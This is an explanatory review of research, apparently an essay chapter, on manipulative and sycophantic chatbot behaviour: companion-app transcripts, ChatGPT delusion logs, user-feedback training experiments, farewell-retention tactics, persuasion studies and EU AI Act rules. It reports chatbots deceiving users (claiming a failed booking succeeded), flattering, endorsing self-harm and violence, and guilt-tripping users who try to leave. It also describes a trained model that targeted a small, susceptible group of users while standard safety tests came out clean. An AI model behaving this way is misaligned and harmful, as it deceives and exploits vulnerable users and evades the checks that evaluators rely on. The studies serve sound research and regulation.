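The reviews also give some information about the company's role. Complaints rose after Replika's avatars began sending selfies in September 2022 and peaked that December, when male avatars started sending erotic ones. (The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months before that.) Complaints fell after Luka restricted sexual features. In 93 of the 800 reviews, users complained that Replika had turned the conversation romantic or sexual and then asked for money, in some cases by sending a blurred picture followed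 by an advertisement for a subscription. Someone had to put the payment screen behind an erotic picture, so there is less doubt about its purpose than about the purpose of Replika's stated wish for a necklace. We can't tell from the reviews whether anyone meant to send such pictures to people who had asked for a friend.

### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues also assign the chatbot one of four roles, depending on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part:

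| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or allows it |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot starts it** | Perpetrator: it insults a user without provocation | Instigator: it brings up smoking and says it likes to smoke |
| **User starts it** | Facilitator: it offers to help a user who wants to drink heavily | Enabler: it responds cheerfully when a user mentions suicide |

The distinction is useful because sycophancy mostly belongs in the bottom row, whereas people usually imagine an abuser in the top left. But the paper doesn't report how often Replika played each role, and screenshots would be a poor source for those figures because users decide where they begin. An insult that looks unprovoked may have followed an hour of teasing. Some of the violence in the sample also came from a popular challenge in which forum members gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do.

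Zhang and colleagues say that an AI acting as a perpetrator "bears the highest degree of responsibility". The table records who began and who took part, but not who is to blame, so it doesn't support this claim. Their practical recommendation, that developers should answer for what their systems start, is easier to defend and doesn't require blaming the chatbot.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

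Unlike screenshots, the logs that Moore and colleagues collected can show whether conduct forms a pattern. Several cover more than two years. On average, the chatbot claimed a unique connection in 7.7% of its messages and claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2%. Of the 19 users, 17 received at least five claims of a unique connection.

Clinicians worry about a remark like "only I understand you" partly because of the behaviour that tends to follow it. In these logs, the remark was usually repeated. However, none of the study's 28 codes covers threats, attempts to make the user feel guilty about leaving, or advice to avoid particular people, so the study can't show whether the remark is accompanied by the rest of a controlling partner's behaviour.

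In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in return. Conversations also continued for much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. This may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to turn romantic.

One log comes closer to gaslighting. The user had come to believe that AI was sentient, and showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew that suggested it was not. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. A friend's sincere belief would partly excuse doing this, but it is hard to see an equivalent excuse for a chatbot.

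The study's most alarming figures are its least reliable. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot soon discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Moore and colleagues mostly report that it encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases, but in one place they give 17%. They checked by hand every user message flagged as suicidal or violent, but not every flagged chatbot reply. In the test sample, human coders accepted only three of the ten messages that Gemini had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of ten for violence. Most of the violent messages also came from very few people. The paper quotes a reply that endorsed revenge, so the chatbot did encourage violence at least once, but the percentages for encouragement may be much too high.

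Agreement between human coders was also poor (kappa = 0.17) for one of the most common codes, which marks messages that give the user or their ideas grand significance, for example by comparing them to great scientists. On average, 37.5% of chatbot messages received this code. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

About four-fifths of the chats with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes a test of whether newer models behave better. The researchers made 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and had current models write the next replies. They checked these replies for 16 of Moore and colleagues' codes and compared the results with those for the original replies. The newer models still showed the same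 kinds of behaviour. The test is demanding because each model continues a conversation that another model has already helped to lead astray, but this can happen in real use, since users sometimes return to an old conversation after an update.

### Ordinary conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had not reported any harm, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors were at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest.

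Sharma and colleagues asked whether a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their values, rather than whether it contained manipulation or abuse. They call this "disempowerment potential" and rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rating would be severe if a chatbot told a user that he was right about a government plot against him, or if it let him hand over most of his decisions, even if each piece of advice was sensible and he had begged for it.

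Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The two other kinds of severe potential were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was concentrated in personal subjects, appearing in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software, which make up about 40% of Claude's use. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

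Among the conversations that could distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement, and the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude sometimes called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. A friend who did this after one angry phone call would be a bad influence, and hearing this about her friends could separate Ruth from them as effectively as the message she received. But users typically looked for this kind of agreement and built on it, which suggests Claude was more often an enabler than an instigator.

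The study also found evidence of actual harm, such as users who acted on conspiracy theories Claude had endorsed, or who regretted sending messages it had written. One wrote, "it wasn't me". Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice don't always go back to the conversation to say so.

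In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. This fits the worry that training on user feedback rewards such replies, but it doesn't show that the training caused them. The share of these conversations in the set also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

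Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Outsiders can't check the ratings because the conversations are private.

### Conversations staged by evaluators

Evaluators can also talk to a chatbot themselves, which lets them choose the situation and see the whole exchange. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta instructed to provide cognitive behavioural therapy. Trained peer counsellors took the client's part in 110 self-counselling sessions with the models, and licensed psychologists reviewed further sessions simulated from real counselling conversations. The researchers compared the models' behaviour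 with professional codes of conduct and identified 15 ethical risks, including poor collaboration with the client, cultural insensitivity and failure to respond properly in a crisis.

Another of the 15 risks is "deceptive empathy", as when a model says "I understand". Therapists often say this too, so the objection is that it is untrue when a model says it. The failures in a crisis, by contrast, would also breach a human therapist's duties. These sessions can show that a model breaks a professional rule, but the list of risks does not show how often users encounter them.

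*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compares language models with human peer counsellors, which most of this research does not do. When a client disclosed substance use, self-harm or a specific disorder, the models kept offering support even though the problem was beyond their ability. They also agreed too readily with clients' accounts of harmful behaviour. The researchers note that the standard scale for rating cognitive therapists doesn't explicitly cover these failures. A scale written for people may leave out mistakes that trained people seldom make.

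Professional rules also vary by country. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) builds its test scenarios from Chinese codes and guidelines for psychological services. Among other things, it checks whether a model directs the user to the right kind of service and correctly states the authority behind its advice.

In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025), the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as distressed teenagers and put six dangerous or unwise proposals to each of ten therapy bots. The bots endorsed the proposal in 19 of the 60 cases, and none opposed all six. Every bot objected to trying cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month. The bots therefore did best when a single word made the danger obvious. A counsellor who approved the girl's plan would also be failing her, but nobody would call that manipulation.

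*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a 2025 report on Character.AI by the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, uses harsher terms. Adult testers using accounts registered to children talked to 50 characters for a total of 50 hours and counted 669 harmful interactions. The largest category, with 296, was grooming and sexual exploitation. Grooming normally means winning a child's trust to abuse the child. The testers could see sexual messages, flattery and requests to keep secrets from parents, but they had to infer the purpose. Parents have good reason to want such messages stopped even if there was no purpose behind them. Moore and colleagues mention that Character.AI has since announced an end to open-ended role-play for under-18s.

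### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Sample | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Screenshots posted by Replika users | Any of 13 harmful behaviours | 23% of excerpts coded by hand |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | Google Play reviews of Replika | Complaints of sexual harassment | 0.5% of all reviews |
| Moore and colleagues | Logs from 19 people who had reportedly been harmed | Claims of a unique connection | 7.7% of chatbot messages |
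| Sharma and colleagues | A week of Claude conversations | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | The relationship and lifestyle conversations in that week | Moderate or severe potential of any kind | About 8% of conversations |
| Clark | 60 staged proposals | Endorsement of the proposal | 32% of proposals |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative | 50 hours of staged chats | Harmful interactions | 13 an hour |

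These figures measure different things, since some are rates per review, some per message and some per conversation, and a long conversation has more chances to contain something bad. The threshold also matters. In the Claude study alone, the rate rises from below one in a thousand to about one in twelve when the researchers look only at personal subjects and include moderate cases of all three kinds.

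The choice of sample probably matters most, because people post screenshots of conversations that are funny, touching or shocking. Suppose one Replika conversation in a thousand contained something harmful, and users were 300 times as likely to post those conversations as the others. About 23% of the posted conversations would then be harmful, which is what the coders found. If users were only ten times as likely to post them, the same result would mean that nearly 3% of all conversations were harmful. The screenshots are consistent with both rates. Shame may also have the opposite effect and keep the most distressing conversations off the forum.

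Moore and colleagues' sample is more extreme because they excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. One user supplied 31% of the messages, although averaging across users reduces that person's influence on the results. Without similar logs from people who came to no harm, we can't tell whether claims of a unique connection are more common in conversations that go wrong. The logs do show how such a conversation can develop over months, which a random sample of single conversations would miss.

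Adversarial testers find problems quickly because they look for them, so an hour in which a tester keeps steering towards romance is weak evidence of what an average child's hour on the same app is like. But teenagers do make proposals like Clark's, and a product for distressed teenagers ought to handle them however rarely they come up. Staged tests are also the fairest way to compare products, since every bot gets the same proposals.

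Almost none of these studies applied their codes to messages from people. If the same coders read 2,000 posted screenshots of texts from people's boyfriends, they would find plenty of control, disregard and verbal abuse, perhaps in more than 23% of them. Without a comparable figure for people, the studies can identify messages that would be wrong from anyone, but they cannot show whether chatbots behave worse than people.

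## What controlled experiments show

Transcript studies record which messages chatbots send, but not why they send them or what the reader would have done without them. Experimenters can learn more by changing one thing, such as the feedback a model gets in training or the reply a person receives, and keeping the rest the same. They have used such experiments to look for the causes of manipulative behavior, measure its effects, and compare how people judge the same act by a machine and by a person.

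### Training a model on its users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people if its developer merely rewarded it for pleasing them. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate users who gave its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make the well-rated replies more likely, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

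In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful and rewarded replies that encouraged them to do it. The original model hardly ever gave such replies. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug abuse, violence and theft, sometimes with practical advice. This is an extreme form of sycophancy, since the chatbot was endorsing a wish the user already had.

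In another setting, the model had to make a booking, but the tool failed and the user couldn't see this. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. It also learned to ask users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A travel agent who said this to hide a failed booking would be manipulating his customer. The model may not have had any such plan, but training made the remark more common because it improved ratings. This is close to Pepp and colleagues' condition that the conduct's influence on people helps explain why it occurs.

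Most real users would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible to such advice. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It distinguished these users by their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The result held even when the researchers removed the mention of gullibility. A tester who read thirty of these conversations at random would more likely than not find no susceptible users.

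Standard tests did not detect the problem either. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful advice.

Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried more often to talk users out of making one, which the second model was less able to identify as harmful.

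The researchers instructed some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. They also concede that one setting, in which users try something dangerous, enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic.

The experiment also does not show that the model intended harm. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often included proposals to deceive users for their own benefit. If a person wrote this in a diary, it would be good evidence that they were manipulating others with good intentions. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

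The models used in the experiments are now old and small, but the same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, which were up to three times the size. A real case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

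Models also appear to have become more likely to behave like someone seeking a relationship. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on this behavior, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by almost a point a year. The paper suggests that developers may be causing this by training on preferences that people express after a single conversation, though it did not test this by training models in different ways.

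Training can probably also reduce such habits, as the drop in sycophancy between Anthropic's models suggests. Developers therefore have some control over whether a model flatters people, even if they never intended it to.

### What companion apps say when users leave

Williams and colleagues built their own manipulative models. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for manipulation in products that people already use, focusing on when a user says goodbye. Many of the companies that make these products earn more if users stay longer, so they have a reason to delay their leaving.

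The team tested six popular apps with 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user, made small talk for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers read each app's reply and agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The table illustrates all but one with a message the researchers later used in experiments.

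| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
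| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, had no such replies.

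Some of these replies would be unremarkable from a person. A host who says "You're leaving already?" is usually being polite. But even without any of the premature-exit replies, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative. "I exist solely for you" would be alarming from anyone, especially after only four messages.

The 37% figure applies only when users say goodbye, and most conversations end without a goodbye. In three sets of earlier conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 23% of those with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% of those with each of the other two, Flourish and a companion built for research. If 12% were typical and the apps behaved as they did in the audit, about one conversation in 23 would contain a manipulative reply to a farewell. People who talked for longer said goodbye more often, so the most devoted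 users would probably see more of these replies.

The researchers sent all six apps the same kind of small talk and the same farewells, so the differences in the replies must come mostly from the products. It is less clear which part of the product is responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters, and a clingy reply could come from the character's description, the company's instructions or the training of the underlying model. De Freitas and colleagues attribute Flourish's good record to its focus on wellbeing. A single app is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay when they say goodbye.

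### How people respond to a manipulative goodbye

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could end the conversation at once or go on for up to ten more minutes.

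In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange in which a fictional app gave one of the same manipulative replies or a curt "Okay. That's all for now". They then rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table gives the average results of both experiments.

| Reply to the farewell | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
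|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye did. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported that engagement after the goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. The multiple is large partly because people who got a friendly goodbye sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for about a minute and a half.

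Part of this effect may be unrelated to manipulation, because "I want to say one more thing" practically requires an answer, whereas "Goodbye and take care" ends a conversation. The experiment didn't test whether an innocent question from Jessie, such as whether the chat had been useful, would also have kept people for a minute.

Most participants who kept writing still seemed to want to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant sent at least one more message, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and some tried to comfort Jessie as they left. When Jessie told one person that it was afraid of being left alone, they answered, "You have been more than enough." Others were less gentle, and one wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The objection that a user can always leave is therefore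 true of these participants, but many of them first spent time being considerate to a program.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how they had felt. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed for the "one more thing", and anger helped explain why they wrote more after each of the five replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, although several of the replies seem designed to produce guilt. Guilt may require a longer relationship than a fifteen-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot.

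In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after a 5-minute conversation and a 15-minute one. It made people more curious but did not make them enjoy the conversation more, which is some evidence against the defence that users stay because they are having a good time.

The people who only read the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye. But they wanted to stop using the app only when the reply was needy, demanding or forceful. Their wish to stop was no higher after "one more thing", the reply that kept people longest, than after the neutral goodbye. A company that watches complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to remove that reply. In an April 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) added that curiosity is less likely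 to make people stay if they perceive a manipulative intent. Users may be able to protect themselves if they recognise the tactic.

### Persuasion with a hidden aim

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro chatbot could change people's opinions and choices. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

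Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then read cards with mostly one-sided arguments, and the others talked to the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. One version of the instructions called for particular manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt, and the other prohibited inventing facts or deceiving anyone. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by donating part of their payment to what they believed was a real campaign.

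In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative techniques when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it wasn't, although it still had a hidden goal to pursue. The most common techniques were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and speaking ill of others.

Both versions of the model changed people's opinions about policy and investments more than the cards did. But the version with manipulative instructions was usually no more effective than the other, though it used manipulative techniques more than three times as often. The results for supplements were weaker. Only the version with manipulative instructions was better than the cards at changing people's minds, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening the opinions of people who already leaned its way.

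Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure manipulative behaviour separately from its success. This fits how we judge people, since a flatmate who tries to make Ruth feel guilty has treated her badly even if it doesn't work. The results are less useful for estimating how much harm manipulation does. Some participants talked to the model while others only read cards, so conversation itself may account for much of the difference between the groups.

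Users changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it spoke ill of others or made users doubt their surroundings. This doesn't show that guilt is ineffective, because the model may have tried it mainly on users who were already resisting.

The intention in this study is also clear, because the researchers wrote the hidden goal themselves. They did not test companionship or romance, where the goal would more often be to retain the user than to change her investments.

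A chatbot's sycophancy can affect people's relationships even if the chatbot has no hidden goal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They were also more willing to use the model again and rated its replies as better, which is why training on such ratings is risky. This is close to Ruth's situation, except that the chatbot only had to agree with her about her friends, without claiming any special understanding of her.

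### A month of daily conversations

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, whereas clinicians worry about months of use. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the same model and asked them to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed personal and emotional subjects, and others British politics.

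The researchers varied how strongly the model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. They first identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to acting like a companion, which included humour, claims to have feelings and personal experiences, and signs of interest in the user. Adding some of this pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. Unlike written instructions, this method can be adjusted somewhat like a dose, and participants can't easily undo it through conversation.

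At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to like the formal versions more. The warmer versions also increased attachment. On average over the month, their users reported being 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end of the month they were 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Their sadness at these endings grew over the month, even as they came to feel less understood.

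Kirk and colleagues compare this to the distinction psychologists make between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave gambling long after he has stopped enjoying it. In the study, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a formal one. If the warm version also discussed emotional subjects, it would be one for every 11.

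These are signs of dependence in ordinary users, not cases of addiction, and the average effects are small. The month of conversations with a warmer model had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed emotional subjects ended in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but this doesn't show that the emotional conversations hurt them. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed emotional subjects were no worse off and those who discussed politics were better off. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomise people between the month-long and single-conversation groups.

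People became most attached to a moderately warm model, while a very warm one put them off. The researchers estimated that typical models released in 2025 were closer to the moderately warm version than to the formal or the very warm one.

Most of the behaviours that Kirk and colleagues increased would be friendly coming from a person, though claiming experiences one has never had would be dishonest. None involves running down a user's friends or pleading with her to stay, yet they increased attachment. Someone who checks a transcript one message at a time for lines that would be wrong from a person could miss this effect, because it builds up over many messages.

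### Judging a person and a machine for the same act

Psychologists have tested a similar comparison between humans and machines by telling one group that a person did something and another group that a machine did it.

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) used dozens of such paired scenarios in *How Humans Judge Machines*. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town, and a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the inhabitants for certain and taking an even chance of saving everyone. When the gamble failed, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, although the same number had died. The politician seems to get credit for trying to save everyone. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome.

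If people judge chatbots this way, they already hold them to a different standard. Suppose the message Ruth received came from a kind but foolish flatmate and led her to drop her friends. People might forgive him because he meant well, but they would not make the same allowance for a chatbot. The standard can also be more lenient for chatbots. People might shrug off a chatbot's message if Ruth ignored it, but a flatmate who tried to isolate her and failed would still have done something nasty.

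Lying depends more obviously on intention, since someone who says something false by mistake has not lied. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave people matched stories in which a human or a robot says something deceptive. People were as willing to call the robot's statement a lie as the human's. They were also willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, and they blamed it about as much as the human. At least in this case, ordinary speakers don't reserve the word "lie" for beings with minds like ours, even though it implies intention.

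*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when one AI acted immorally, people thought worse of AIs in general. When a human assistant did the same, people thought worse of human assistants but not of all humans. This may be because people know thousands of other humans and have much less experience of AI. Judging AIs as a group could be unfair to a well-designed chatbot, though it is more reasonable if many products run on the same model.

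People may also distrust what a machine says about right and wrong. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), participants rated justifications that people and language models had written for moral judgements. They agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, even though they preferred the ones a machine had actually written in the more personal dilemmas. But people may be quicker to guess that a machine wrote an answer if they dislike it, so the belief may not have caused the disagreement. The study also measured agreement with reasons, not blame for conduct.

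The nearest evidence about manipulation comes from people who took part in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with Jessie. Several discussed it on Reddit afterwards and, without any prompting, described the chatbot as they might a person. They called it "clingy" and "possessive", and one was reminded of a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide if he left her. In the experiment with the fictional app, people rated the company's liability at an average of 76 out of 100 when the reply was needy or forceful, compared with 58 after the neutral goodbye. But nobody in that experiment read the same messages presented as texts from a person, so we can't tell whether they would have judged a person more harshly.

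These judgements show how people use words such as "lie" and "manipulative", so they are relevant to whether calling a chatbot manipulative stretches the word's ordinary meaning. They are much weaker evidence that a chatbot deserves blame, because people also attribute intentions to things that have none. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Nearly all the students described the shapes as if they were alive, and many saw the larger triangle as a bully.

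## How law treats manipulation without a human manipulator

A court has to decide a case even if philosophers haven't settled whether a chatbot intends anything. Lawmakers have dealt with this in a few ways. A rule can ban certain conduct regardless of intent, impute a state of mind to the company, or treat the chatbot as a product that the company must make safe enough. Most rules combine these approaches, and a word or two in the text often makes intent relevant again.

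### The EU ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a), in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Chapter II*, covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies if "the objective, or the effect" of the techniques is to materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision. The impairment must also lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

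The word "purposefully" seems to require a purpose, but "effect" does not. One way to reconcile them is to apply "purposefully" to the technique and "effect" to its result. Suppose a company deliberately writes guilt-inducing messages to sell subscriptions, and one of them leads a user to break with his family. The ban could apply because the company chose the technique, even though it didn't want that result. But on this reading somebody still has to choose the technique, so the ban would not cover a message that is only a by-product of training.

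The drafting history favours a broader reading. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how lawmakers widened the original proposal, which covered only subliminal techniques and systems intended to modify behaviour. They added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to unintended distortion of behaviour.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 29*, which helps explain the law's purpose, a company can break the law without "the intention to cause significant harm". The law could still require an intention to manipulate. For example, a fraudster who sells worthless pills intends to deceive his customers but may not want them to fall ill. The recital adds that one may not be able to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. This suggests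 that one may assume it in other cases.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are "designed or objectively aim to" influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy. The Act's ban therefore covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". According to the guidelines, a model may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them, or because they earn high scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

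The second example closely matches Pepp and colleagues' condition that manipulative behaviour occurs partly because it works on people. The first is broader. A model that has learned possessive lines from novels would not meet that condition, but the European Commission would apparently still count it as manipulative.

The guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company that never looked for such behaviour could hardly rely on this exception. The test is therefore close to one of negligence, since it depends on what the company did to prevent the problem rather than on what it wanted.

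The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The court could give "purposefully" more weight. It would have some reason to, since companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the guidelines call for a narrow interpretation because of these high fines.

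### How much distortion and how much harm

The ban doesn't require proof of intent, but it is still hard to trigger because the technique must substantially reduce someone's ability to decide for themselves. Authorities normally ask how it would affect an average member of the group it reaches, though they can consider a particular individual if the system tailors its influence to each user, as chatbots do.

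The harm must also be significant. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. To judge significance, the European Commission lists the harm's severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible. One of its examples is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes some users into exercising without rest or water, until one has a heart attack. The ban would apply if the company had not taken appropriate precautions, even though it wanted to make people healthier.

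In another of the examples, a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, with a risk of suicidal behaviour, could cause significant harm. In a further example, a companion whose humanlike design merely makes users more engaged is outside the ban if it is not likely to lead to serious harm or unhealthy dependency. By this standard, the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found would probably be lawful if they only kept people on the app for another minute. They would be less likely to be lawful if the app also left many users unable to stop using it.

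A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Commission says that loneliness is not such a situation, since anyone can be lonely, but that exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

### Krook's gaps in European law

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) applies these rules to the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide in 2023. According to his widow, he had talked intensively for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza, which reinforced his despair about the climate and told him that his wife and children were dead. Academics at KU Leuven wrote in an open letter that a person who had done this would have been guilty of inciting suicide.

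Krook thinks the ban could in principle cover the case but calls proof of purposeful manipulation an "exceptionally high bar". The company wanted to offer an engaging, friendly chatbot. It may also have wanted the man's attention, but his death did not serve that aim. Because he was already in despair, it is also hard to show that the chatbot caused his death.

Krook's argument about purpose is weaker now, because the final text of the ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective. Krook relies on a recital from the European Parliament's 2023 draft and describes the ban as covering techniques with the "objective" of distorting behaviour. The problem of causation remains. Krook also doubts that warning labels help much, because people become attached to chatbots they know are machines, and in one study labels increased users' trust.

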